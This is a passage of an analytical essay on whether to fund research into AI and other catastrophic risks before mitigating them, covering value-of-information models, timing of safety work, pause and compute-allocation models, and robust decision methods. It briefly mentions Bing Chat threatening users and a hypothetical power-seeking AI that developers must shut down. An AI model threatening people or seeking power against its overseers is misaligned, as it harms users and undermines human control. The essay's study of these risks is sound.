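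Barrett's probabilities were also rough. He put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from undiscovered bright asteroids at around 1 in 2 million. Dark comets, which are hard to spot, might pose no risk or several times the risk that large asteroids posed before astronomers found most of them. He put the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and 1 in 1,000.

| | Asteroid tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
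|---|---|---|
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, counting nuclear war | 0.04 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, leaving nuclear war out | 0.04 in a million | 0.002 in a million |

The best option therefore depends on which dangers are in the diagram. With nuclear war included, the food stockpile does better on average, although asteroid tracking is better in a fifth of the simulations. Without nuclear war, tracking is better in almost all of them. Barrett calculates that perfect information would be worth $2 billion in the first case and $400 million in the second. The $2 billion is large for a research budget but only about a thousandth of the price of the stockpile.

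Both figures are upper limits because they assume that research would remove all doubt about how large the risks are and how well the measures work. Barrett also assumes a single buyer with no fixed budget, but in practice many governments, charities and companies hold the money and have other uses for it.

The $400 million is also hard to explain. With nuclear war left out, tracking is the better buy in 99.9% of the simulations, so research would almost never change the choice. Barrett argues that research can be worth paying for even then, if it is cheap and reduces the uncertainty enough. But if society was going to buy tracking anyway at the same price, a more precise estimate of what it achieves doesn't make it any better.

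The example doesn't include AI, so its dollar figures don't measure the value of AI research. The change in the best option is more useful. A study of AI risk alone could recommend the wrong measure if another measure, such as better preparation for emergencies, also protected people from pandemics and war. Barrett suggests starting with a rough model of every major danger, then using the value of information to decide which parts to study more closely.

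### Choosing which questions to study

A society that has set a research budget must still decide what to research. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events.

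Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewers first asked the person to estimate the chance of extinction. They then asked which earlier events would change that estimate substantially, leaving out any the person thought less than 10% likely. Finally, they asked how far the estimate would move if each event happened. The answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram that branches from possible events to revised estimates of the risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough that someone could later judge whether each event had occurred.

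Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions, along with some of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting websites. Each question's score measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer could be expected to remove, based on how likely the event was and how far it would change the person's mind. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored about nine times as high on average as the popular ones. Most of the popular questions were about what AI would be able to do, such as play chess or make films, and hardly affected the superforecasters' views on extinction.

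A separate group of 11 experts worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six experts answering each.

| Event | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
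| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI that is seeking power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think a germ able to cause extinction will become cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, there is still no AI that is both very capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The best question is nine times as informative as a popular one, but it would still remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and one person with a strong opinion raised that average a lot. One superforecaster also raised the second question's average a lot by rating it at 25%. So few people took part that the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

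The superforecasters also learned most from events in which AI did visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had aligned a powerful system. For the experts, questions due to be answered between 2040 and 2070 were on average about nine times as informative as those due by 2030. This weakens the case for studying first, because the most useful evidence might arrive long after the money was needed.

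### Learning without changing the decision

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief rather than improvements in decisions, and a larger change in belief doesn't always improve a decision more. In the worked example, if news raised the chance of high risk from 5% to 50%, people would still be right not to pay for mitigation. A much smaller rise, from 55% to 65%, would change the decision.

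In that example, mitigation is worth its price whenever the overall risk is above 1.2%. The worried experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. If both groups faced the costs in the example, the experts would pay at once and the superforecasters would refuse. The answers to most of the questions would not change either group's position. More study would affect the budget only if it greatly changed one group's estimate.

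Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) with Barrett, makes a similar point in GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. Nuclear power reduces the risk from climate change but may help nuclear weapons to spread. Comparing the two effects would require quantifying both, but the comparison is unnecessary if renewable energy is clearly better than nuclear power. Baum thinks that people in his field, himself included, often spend too much time on analysis and too little talking to those who could use it. He recommends starting with a small study to see whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

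A demand for more evidence can also be a way of avoiding a decision. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare recent arguments against regulating AI with claims by opponents of action on tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990 that the science was too uncertain. They also argue that evidence about AI is slanted, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are difficult to measure. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. A government that waits for proof may never get it unless companies are made to share what they know.

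Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that bring out evidence, and they list 15 aims for such rules. This seems the most defensible version of the view that study should come first, since these rules cost much less than a large mitigation programme and would make later research more useful. But governments would have to act before they have the evidence, at least by regulating what companies disclose.

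### Work that informs and protects at once

The worked example treats study and mitigation as separate spending, which undervalues work that does both. Suppose people again put the chance of high risk at 30%, and a project costing 14 units would reveal the true risk. Perfect knowledge is worth only 12 units, so they should turn the project down if it does nothing else. But it could be worth funding if it also removes a tenth of the risk, perhaps because the researchers fix the faults they find.

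That tenth is worth about 6 units on average. The knowledge is now worth 9 rather than 12, because less risk is left for the mitigation programme to remove. The two benefits total about 15 units, so the project is worth its price. A research fund that counted only the knowledge would reject it, and so would a mitigation fund that counted only the protection. Strictly separate budgets can therefore exclude projects that a single budget would rightly fund.

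Events that inform people about the danger can also change it. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI caused a serious but limited incident first. Will Aldred, a reader who questioned this result when the institute posted a summary online, agreed that such an incident would be a sign of dangerous AI. But he pointed out that it might also lower the risk by frightening governments and companies into acting. What people learn from a warning therefore depends partly on how they expect others to respond to it.

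### What waiting costs

The examples so far have assumed that mitigation works just as well after the study as before it. Suppose instead that waiting makes mitigation less effective, and that there is a 70% chance that the risk is high. Acting now has an expected gain of 10.3 units, and perfect knowledge would add another 17.7 if it arrived at once. But if late mitigation removes only 40% of the risk instead of 50%, the gain from acting when the risk is high falls from 40 units to 20. Waiting for the study then has an expected gain of 0.7 × 20 = 14 units, only 3.7 more than acting now. If late mitigation removed less than about 37% of the risk, paying immediately without the study would be better.

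One way to reduce this drawback is to hold back the technology as well as the money during the research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes two ways to learn about a dangerous technology: waiting, which delays its benefits, or developing it further to see what happens, which is risky if the result can't be undone. Going slowly makes it possible to stop later if the results are bad. But the paper judges that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from building bigger systems without causing significant harm. Some evidence about powerful AI may be impossible to get without building it.

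Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a pause for research would pay. In the model, an AI company can stop improving its systems for a while and do safety research, but the systems it already has remain dangerous in the meantime. The value of a month's pause is

(protection learned in the month × danger still ahead) − danger from existing systems during the month

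Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if development continues at full speed for 18 months. A one-year pause at the start, with computing power moved from building stronger AI to safety research, lowers that chance to 15%. A later pause is less valuable because existing systems are already more dangerous and the research has less future danger to prevent. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that starts after about the sixteenth month does more harm than good.

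However, pausing later is sometimes better than pausing at the very start. If stronger systems made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early on no longer applied later, the best time to pause would be a little after nine months. The chance of catastrophe would then be 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

This kind of research makes AI safer directly, while the study in the worked example only shows how dangerous AI is. That helps explain why an early pause does so well in Gan's scenario, but it also makes the result depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provided none, a pause would only give the existing systems more time to cause a catastrophe.

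## The view that work should start early because the date is unknown

A society that studies the risks from AI before working to reduce them is assuming it will have enough time to do both. Nobody knows how much time there is, and some researchers see this as a reason to start reducing the risk before the evidence is available. Their case developed from an exchange between two Oxford researchers about which kinds of work should come first.

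### Groundwork before direct work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that an hour of work can be worth far more or less depending on when someone does it. Work on a specific danger is usually worth more later, because distant problems are hard to foresee clearly. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was not the main danger, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done closer to when the danger arises.

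Course-setting, or working out which dangers and remedies deserve attention, also benefits from an early start, because a movement heading the wrong way gains more from an earlier correction. Training and recruitment benefit too, because they have longer to produce results. Ord guessed that an hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work.

Course-setting is mostly identification and direct work is mostly mitigation, so Ord was close to recommending that identification come first. He made an exception for problems that have to be solved in sequence, because they can't all be left to the final year. He made another for some early research on a particular danger, which may be the only way to learn whether the danger is credible.

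The advice assumed that AI would take decades to reach roughly human level. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of this was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Recruits would then have 25 to 35 years to train and recruit others.

### Why an early arrival deserves extra weight

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that uncertainty about the date favours more direct work now. If AI arrives late, many people will have decades to make it safe. If it arrives early, only the people already working on safety can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort.

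How much this matters depends on how the chance of success responds to effort. Cotton-Barratt assumed that it rises with the logarithm of effort, which is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If making AI safe could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely, then going from 10 to 100 researcher-years raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when 100 have already been done, and about 0.014 when 1,000 have.

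An extra unit of work is therefore worth p × n / r. Here p is the probability that AI arrives in the period in question, n is how well today's researchers can foresee what will be useful, and r is all the effort the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Writing S for AI that arrives soon (within 20 years of 2015) and L for AI that arrives later (in the 50 years after that), the two kinds of work compare as follows:

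value of work on S / value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were:

- relative likelihood, p(S)/p(L): 0.22
- relative foresight, n(S)/n(L): 1.5
- relative scarcity of effort, r(L)/r(S): 10

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on an early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on a late one, even though the early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely.

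This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so anyone who enlarges a field by 1% today makes it 1% larger permanently. A long wait then doesn't dilute today's contribution, because the contribution grows with the field. Its value depends instead on how much work people have already done, since one more researcher is a bigger percentage addition to a small field. The colleagues' median estimate was that the late-arrival problem had received three times as much past work as the early-arrival one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours working on a late arrival.

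Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. The estimates varied so much that the medians are weak evidence. For scarcity alone, they ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest answer to every question changes the ratio from 3.3 to 0.12, and using the highest changes it to 153. The calculation also assumes logarithmic returns, and a different rate of diminishing returns could change the result substantially. It is safest to conclude, as Cotton-Barratt did, that neither kind of work is worth hundreds of times more than the other and that a sensible community would do some of both.

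Concern for reputation is another reason to expect too little work on early arrival. If the chance of early arrival is 1%, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will most likely look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was a good one. People who expect to be judged with hindsight will therefore choose something else.

### What short timelines do to the sums

The period Cotton-Barratt called "soon" ends in 2035, and more than half of it has passed. In 2015, almost everyone thought a later date was much more likely. By January 2026, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* covered planning for three possible dates for the full automation of AI research, the earliest being the end of 2027.

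If an early arrival is now as likely as a late one, the relative likelihood rises from 0.22 to 1. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value ratio becomes 15 and the growth ratio becomes 3, so both favour preparing for an early arrival.

The other inputs have probably changed too. Researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so they have better foresight about an early arrival. But they also do far more safety work on such systems than in 2015, so that effort is less scarce. If the scarcity ratio has fallen from 10 to 2, the direct-value ratio at even odds is 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3, about where it started. And if most past work now concerns AI of the present kind, the growth ratio could fall below 1 again. Shorter forecasts strengthen the case for early direct work, but by less than the change in likelihood alone would imply.

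Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which Cotton-Barratt left out. It estimates that such a future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a rushed transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the slower case would therefore be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the faster one.

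Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists can do the most good by preparing for the earliest dates, while donors may do better to aim at dates nearer ten years away. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before 2027, with so little time to train people or set up organisations. Forethought calls these conclusions rough, and the estimates of the future's value are guesses about politics as much as about AI.

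### How fast a donor should spend

A donor can spend money on AI safety now or invest it and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates the best schedule for a single funder who controls all the charitable money set aside for AI risk, which the paper puts at $4 billion. The risk comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking.

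Each year the funder buys research and influence. Research makes it possible to build AGI safely, and influence makes it more likely that the people building AGI will use that research. Both wear out or lose relevance over time, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with spending at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so Cook and Corlouer weight each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives that year.

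The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year. The figures are approximate.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, donors were spending at most 3% a year, less than the best rate in any of these cases. If the problem is hard, the funder has to spend fast when AGI is near, because there will be no second chance, but should save when AGI is far off, until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder who in 2026 still expects AGI around 2030 has half the time assumed in the first column.

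The loss from spending at the wrong rate varies just as much. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) if AGI is near and the problem is of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% if AGI is distant and the problem is hard.

Saving has risks that a smooth growth rate doesn't capture. Cook and Corlouer listed the FTX Foundation among the field's important funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

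The spending schedule also allows for a "fire alarm", a sign so clear that the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend heavily in the time left. If the alarm gives six months' warning and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, the chance of success is 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it is 56% higher. The possibility of an alarm also makes it best to spend more beforehand. The size of these gains is doubtful, because the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, seems to depend on the units the model uses for money. A real alarm might also be ambiguous, or come too late for anyone to hire and train people.

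*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also finds that short timelines favour faster spending, but its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is expected very soon. Its author admits that the model is wrong. The 5% and 35% figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about investment growth and how research turns into safety, so the advice to spend faster when timelines are short is more reliable than any particular rate.

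### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends so much on the arrival date, better forecasts of that date should be valuable. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate the value of this information, comparing a forecast with a median arrival date of 2027 against one with a median of 2039.

If a funder went from being nearly certain of the later date to being nearly certain of the earlier one, changing its spending to match would raise its chance of success by about 35% to 40%. The opposite shift would raise it by about 20%. But a shift of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence would make almost no difference, and neither would a move from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier date.

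These gains assume that the new belief is correct and that the research changes the funder's mind. If new research has a 10% chance of leading to the larger revision, the average gain is about 4%, which could still justify a cheap study. Cook adds that donors were spending too slowly even for the later date, so they had reason to speed up without waiting for a better forecast.

### Early safety work inside an AI company

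An AI company faces a similar choice about computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, as in Gan's study of pauses, and has a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed.

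In the model, the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger that builds up over the whole period. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so knowledge that halved the danger from the first day would bring H down to 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe to 50%. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of development. If the same knowledge arrived only at the halfway point, H would be 0.87 and the chance of catastrophe 58%.

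Customers also lose much less by giving up a tenth of the total for safety work in the first month than in the last, because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and its models keep improving. The table shows what Gan's laboratory can achieve if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months and work on capability continues as before.

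| Plan | Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51% |

Customers make the same total sacrifice in the last three plans. Moving it towards the start cuts the risk by nearly 7 percentage points more than spreading it evenly. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the twelve-stage plan cuts that chance to 14%.

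These figures show what follows if the AI Futures Project's judgements are right, including that safety research works. They are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the pause cut it only to 50%, the twelve-stage plan would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%. Gan also assumes that the danger is over once AI surpasses the experts.

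The date is fixed in this model, so its case for an early start is separate from Cotton-Barratt's. Even a company that knew exactly when dangerous AI would arrive would have reason to do its safety research first.

### Whose computing power, and what to fix in advance

The extra computing power could also come from capability research. This would slow AI progress and give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that will be freed when capability research ends. In Gan's main case, taking computing power from customers does less harm if they will eventually be able to use more than 63.5% of the total. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

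Other assumptions can reverse this conclusion. If capability research starts with a very large share of resources, losing a little of it causes less delay. Gan cites financial accounts in which the AI company Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its computing spending to paying customers in the first half of 2026. The rest covers free users and internal work as well as research, so research's share is uncertain, but Gan takes the accounts to mean that the resources should come from capability research.

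Gan then considers a regulator who must fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research will work. The regulator faces 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes AI more capable. The regulator uses a minimax regret rule, choosing the constant shares that minimize the worst-case shortfall from what a fully informed regulator would have achieved.

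In the ten cases where safety work does not make AI more capable, the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points. When it does, and customers can use all the computing power that capability research later frees, the shortfall rises to as much as 5.9 points at the 11.5% budget. Learning in advance whether safety work makes AI more capable would remove this shortfall, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not change it.

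This helps divide a budget because it separates the uncertainties that should delay a commitment from those that need not. But the risk can be large even when the shortfall is small. If danger continues after AI surpasses the experts, the same fixed shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, and an informed regulator could do little better.

### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

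He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of AI killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The limit is this high mainly because of his assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised the average time left to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

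The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety improves. If the risk of launching starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the chance with it (1/1,400). When the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch at once. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

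| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

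The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the initial risk was. If safety improves by 10% a year, this threshold is a 19% chance that launching kills everyone. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the risk of dying from AI by about as much as it would increase the risk of dying from something else.

Bostrom expects waiting to be most valuable once a dangerous system exists but before its general release, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help with their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to quickly reach the point where such a system exists and then pause for a few months or years.

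Safety tests during the pause can improve the timing of a system's release, because people can release it sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's model, though, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would pass a given test 80% of the time. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but passing them can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

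He also warns that a badly planned pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Faster chips could also accumulate during the pause and make the eventual advance more sudden.

### Where the arguments part

Bostrom's argument against long delays is compatible with early safety work. In his model, if the risk starts at 50% and extra money for research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 3.4%. People now alive would benefit from both the shorter wait and the lower risk. Gan's customer-funded plans fit well with this because they pay for more safety research without slowing AI development.

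The sharper disagreement is over when safety research works best. Ord and Bostrom both expect researchers to do better once they can observe the danger directly. Gan's laboratory does the most safety work at the start, and this would change only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month. Even a threefold rise over the 18 months would not be enough. The burst of progress Bostrom expects might be large enough, but nobody can know before such systems exist.

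The timing of the danger also matters. In Bostrom's models the AI catastrophe happens at launch, so there is still time to learn between building a dangerous system and launching it. In Gan's, people can lose control while the laboratory is still training and using its systems. If Gan is right, a plan that leaves most of the safety work for a final pause may leave it too late.

Bostrom arrives at a short wait largely because he leaves out future generations, a question he set aside for later work. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would not hurry to prevent ordinary deaths, but would worry about other causes of extinction during the wait. If those causes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the same kind of calculation would allow a launch only once the AI risk was below 1%. That would take about 38 years,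 rather than 9.4.

A late pause also needs someone able to stop. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and some of his recommended pauses last years. A pause longer than the lead would need rivals to agree and inspectors to check that large computing centres were idle. Governments that wanted that option would have to start preparing before they knew whether they would need it.

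## The view that plans should hold up under many assumptions

Preparing for a pause that may never be needed looks wasteful to someone planning for the most likely future, but more sensible to someone considering how a plan would do in all plausible futures. Lempert and others at RAND developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making. It is used to find a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none.

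### How Robust Decision Making works

Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the plan that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend running the analysis backward, by starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which it would fail. The work goes in a cycle:

1. People with a stake in the decision list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
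2. Analysts build a computer model that links the options to results. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and each set represents one plausible future.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. Everyone looks for ways to fix the weaknesses, weighs what the fixes would cost, and repeats the process with the revised plan.

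The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, began doing this with RAND in 2007. Its existing plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures. It counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

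The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. RAND had varied six uncertain factors, but failure depended on changes in three of them occurring together: at least 10% less rain, a drop of at least 3% in the rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

The agency could then improve the plan without agreeing on how likely a dry future was. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting if it grew too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand recycling and store more water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Taking more measures immediately would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

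These failures were simulated, so the figures don't show that the agency's customers ended up better off. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) points out that the method is too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

The method can also reveal when a conclusion depends too heavily on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress compensated those owners at almost any level above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee. Jones's budgets for AI safety similarly depend on his assumption that spending could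 remove half of the risk.

### From water to AI

Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, argues that rapid change makes experts more necessary and less reliable. People's intuition will fail them in a world transformed by growth and disruptive technologies, but experts will be surprised too. He wants experts to help find policies that turn out well "no matter what the future brings", rather than try to predict what will happen. In his paper on the "Great Acceleration", the surge in human activity over the past 75 years, he adds that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust. He wants experts to develop plans with the people who will have to live with them.

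It is too strong to promise good results whatever happens, since even the revised water plan failed in an eighth of the futures. In addition, Lempert's essay is mainly about climate change, where researchers have had decades to build and test models.

Applications to AI are still mostly proposals. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a consultancy that would run thousands of simulated futures for organisations working on AI policy. Its author knew of nobody doing this. One example is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips. China might blockade the island or invade it, the chip factories might be destroyed or captured intact, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips. A few written scenarios could not cover all the combinations. The author also warns that organisations sharing one model could all make the same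 mistake, whereas their separate plans might fail at different times.

Lempert has also worked on AI policy, using a different method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop where 12 people considered two desirable futures for 2045 and discussed how society might reach them. The organisers hoped to find near-term policies that would suit many such futures. The participants discussed more flexible regulation and international cooperation, but existential risk was deliberately excluded.

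*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) is closer to the problem of dividing a budget. It recommends that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities they would need in each. Since governments could not afford every capability, they should favour those that are useful in many scenarios or give low-cost protection against the worst ones. The paper suggests Robust Decision Making as a way to choose. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and on keeping its options open, rather than on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

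A full analysis would need a model that links spending to the risk of catastrophe. The water agency could use an established type of model for water systems, but AI has no equivalent. Supporters of the method reply that a model doesn't have to predict anything and only has to show what would follow from each assumption. That is a fair answer when people disagree about the numbers to put into a model, but it is less convincing when the model leaves something out. For instance, if a model could not represent a gradual loss of human influence, researchers could run it ten thousand times without learning which plans protect against one.

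### Three plans in three futures

An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning applies to identification and mitigation. Suppose a society can spend most of its budget on mitigation, most of it on identification, or split it between the two. The danger may come soon in a familiar form, later in an unfamiliar form, or never become serious. The table shows the total loss in each case, counting the money spent and the harm done.

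| Plan | Near, familiar danger | Later, unfamiliar danger | No serious danger | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation-heavy | 20 | 70 | 25 | 70 | 40 |
| Identification-heavy | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Mixed | 30 | 40 | 18 | 40 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between how a plan turns out and how the best available plan would have turned out in the same future:

regret = loss from the chosen plan − smallest loss from any plan in that future

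If the danger comes soon, the identification-heavy plan loses 60 units and the mitigation-heavy plan loses 20, so a society that chose identification has a regret of 40. The mixed plan is never more than 10 units worse than the best choice. It is therefore the best plan under minimax regret, the rule Gan's regulator used, which is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. It is also the best plan for a society that wants to minimize its worst loss.

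Someone who is confident about the odds may do better with another plan. If the chances of the three futures are 80%, 10% and 10%, the expected losses are:

- mitigation-heavy: 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 25 = 25.5
- identification-heavy: 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 52
- mixed: 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 18 = 29.8

The mitigation-heavy plan is best at these odds. If the chances are instead 10%, 30% and 60%, the expected losses are 38, 21 and 25.8, and the identification-heavy plan is best.

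In Robust Decision Making, analysts start with a plan, here the mixed one, and work out what people would have to believe to reject it. Suppose everyone puts the chance of no serious danger at 10%. The mixed plan then has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a near danger is between about 25% and 69%. People whose estimates fall in that range can agree on the plan even if they disagree about the odds.

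The mixed plan does well partly because the example assumes diminishing returns to each kind of work. If half-finished mitigation and half-finished research were both nearly useless, the mixed plan might lose 65 units to a near danger and 75 to a later one. Its largest regret would then be 45, the worst of the three plans.

### Regret or the worst loss

Minimax regret and minimising the worst loss can lead to different choices. Suppose there is a fourth future in which AI kills everyone whatever people do, and the loss is 999 units under the identification-heavy plan and 1,000 under the others. A society that minimised its worst loss would choose the identification-heavy plan to save one unit in that future. Under minimax regret it would keep the mix, because the choice of plan makes almost no difference there.

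*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as a reason to prefer minimax regret. It also compares the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, where each cost is drawn from between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 under the worst-cost rule.

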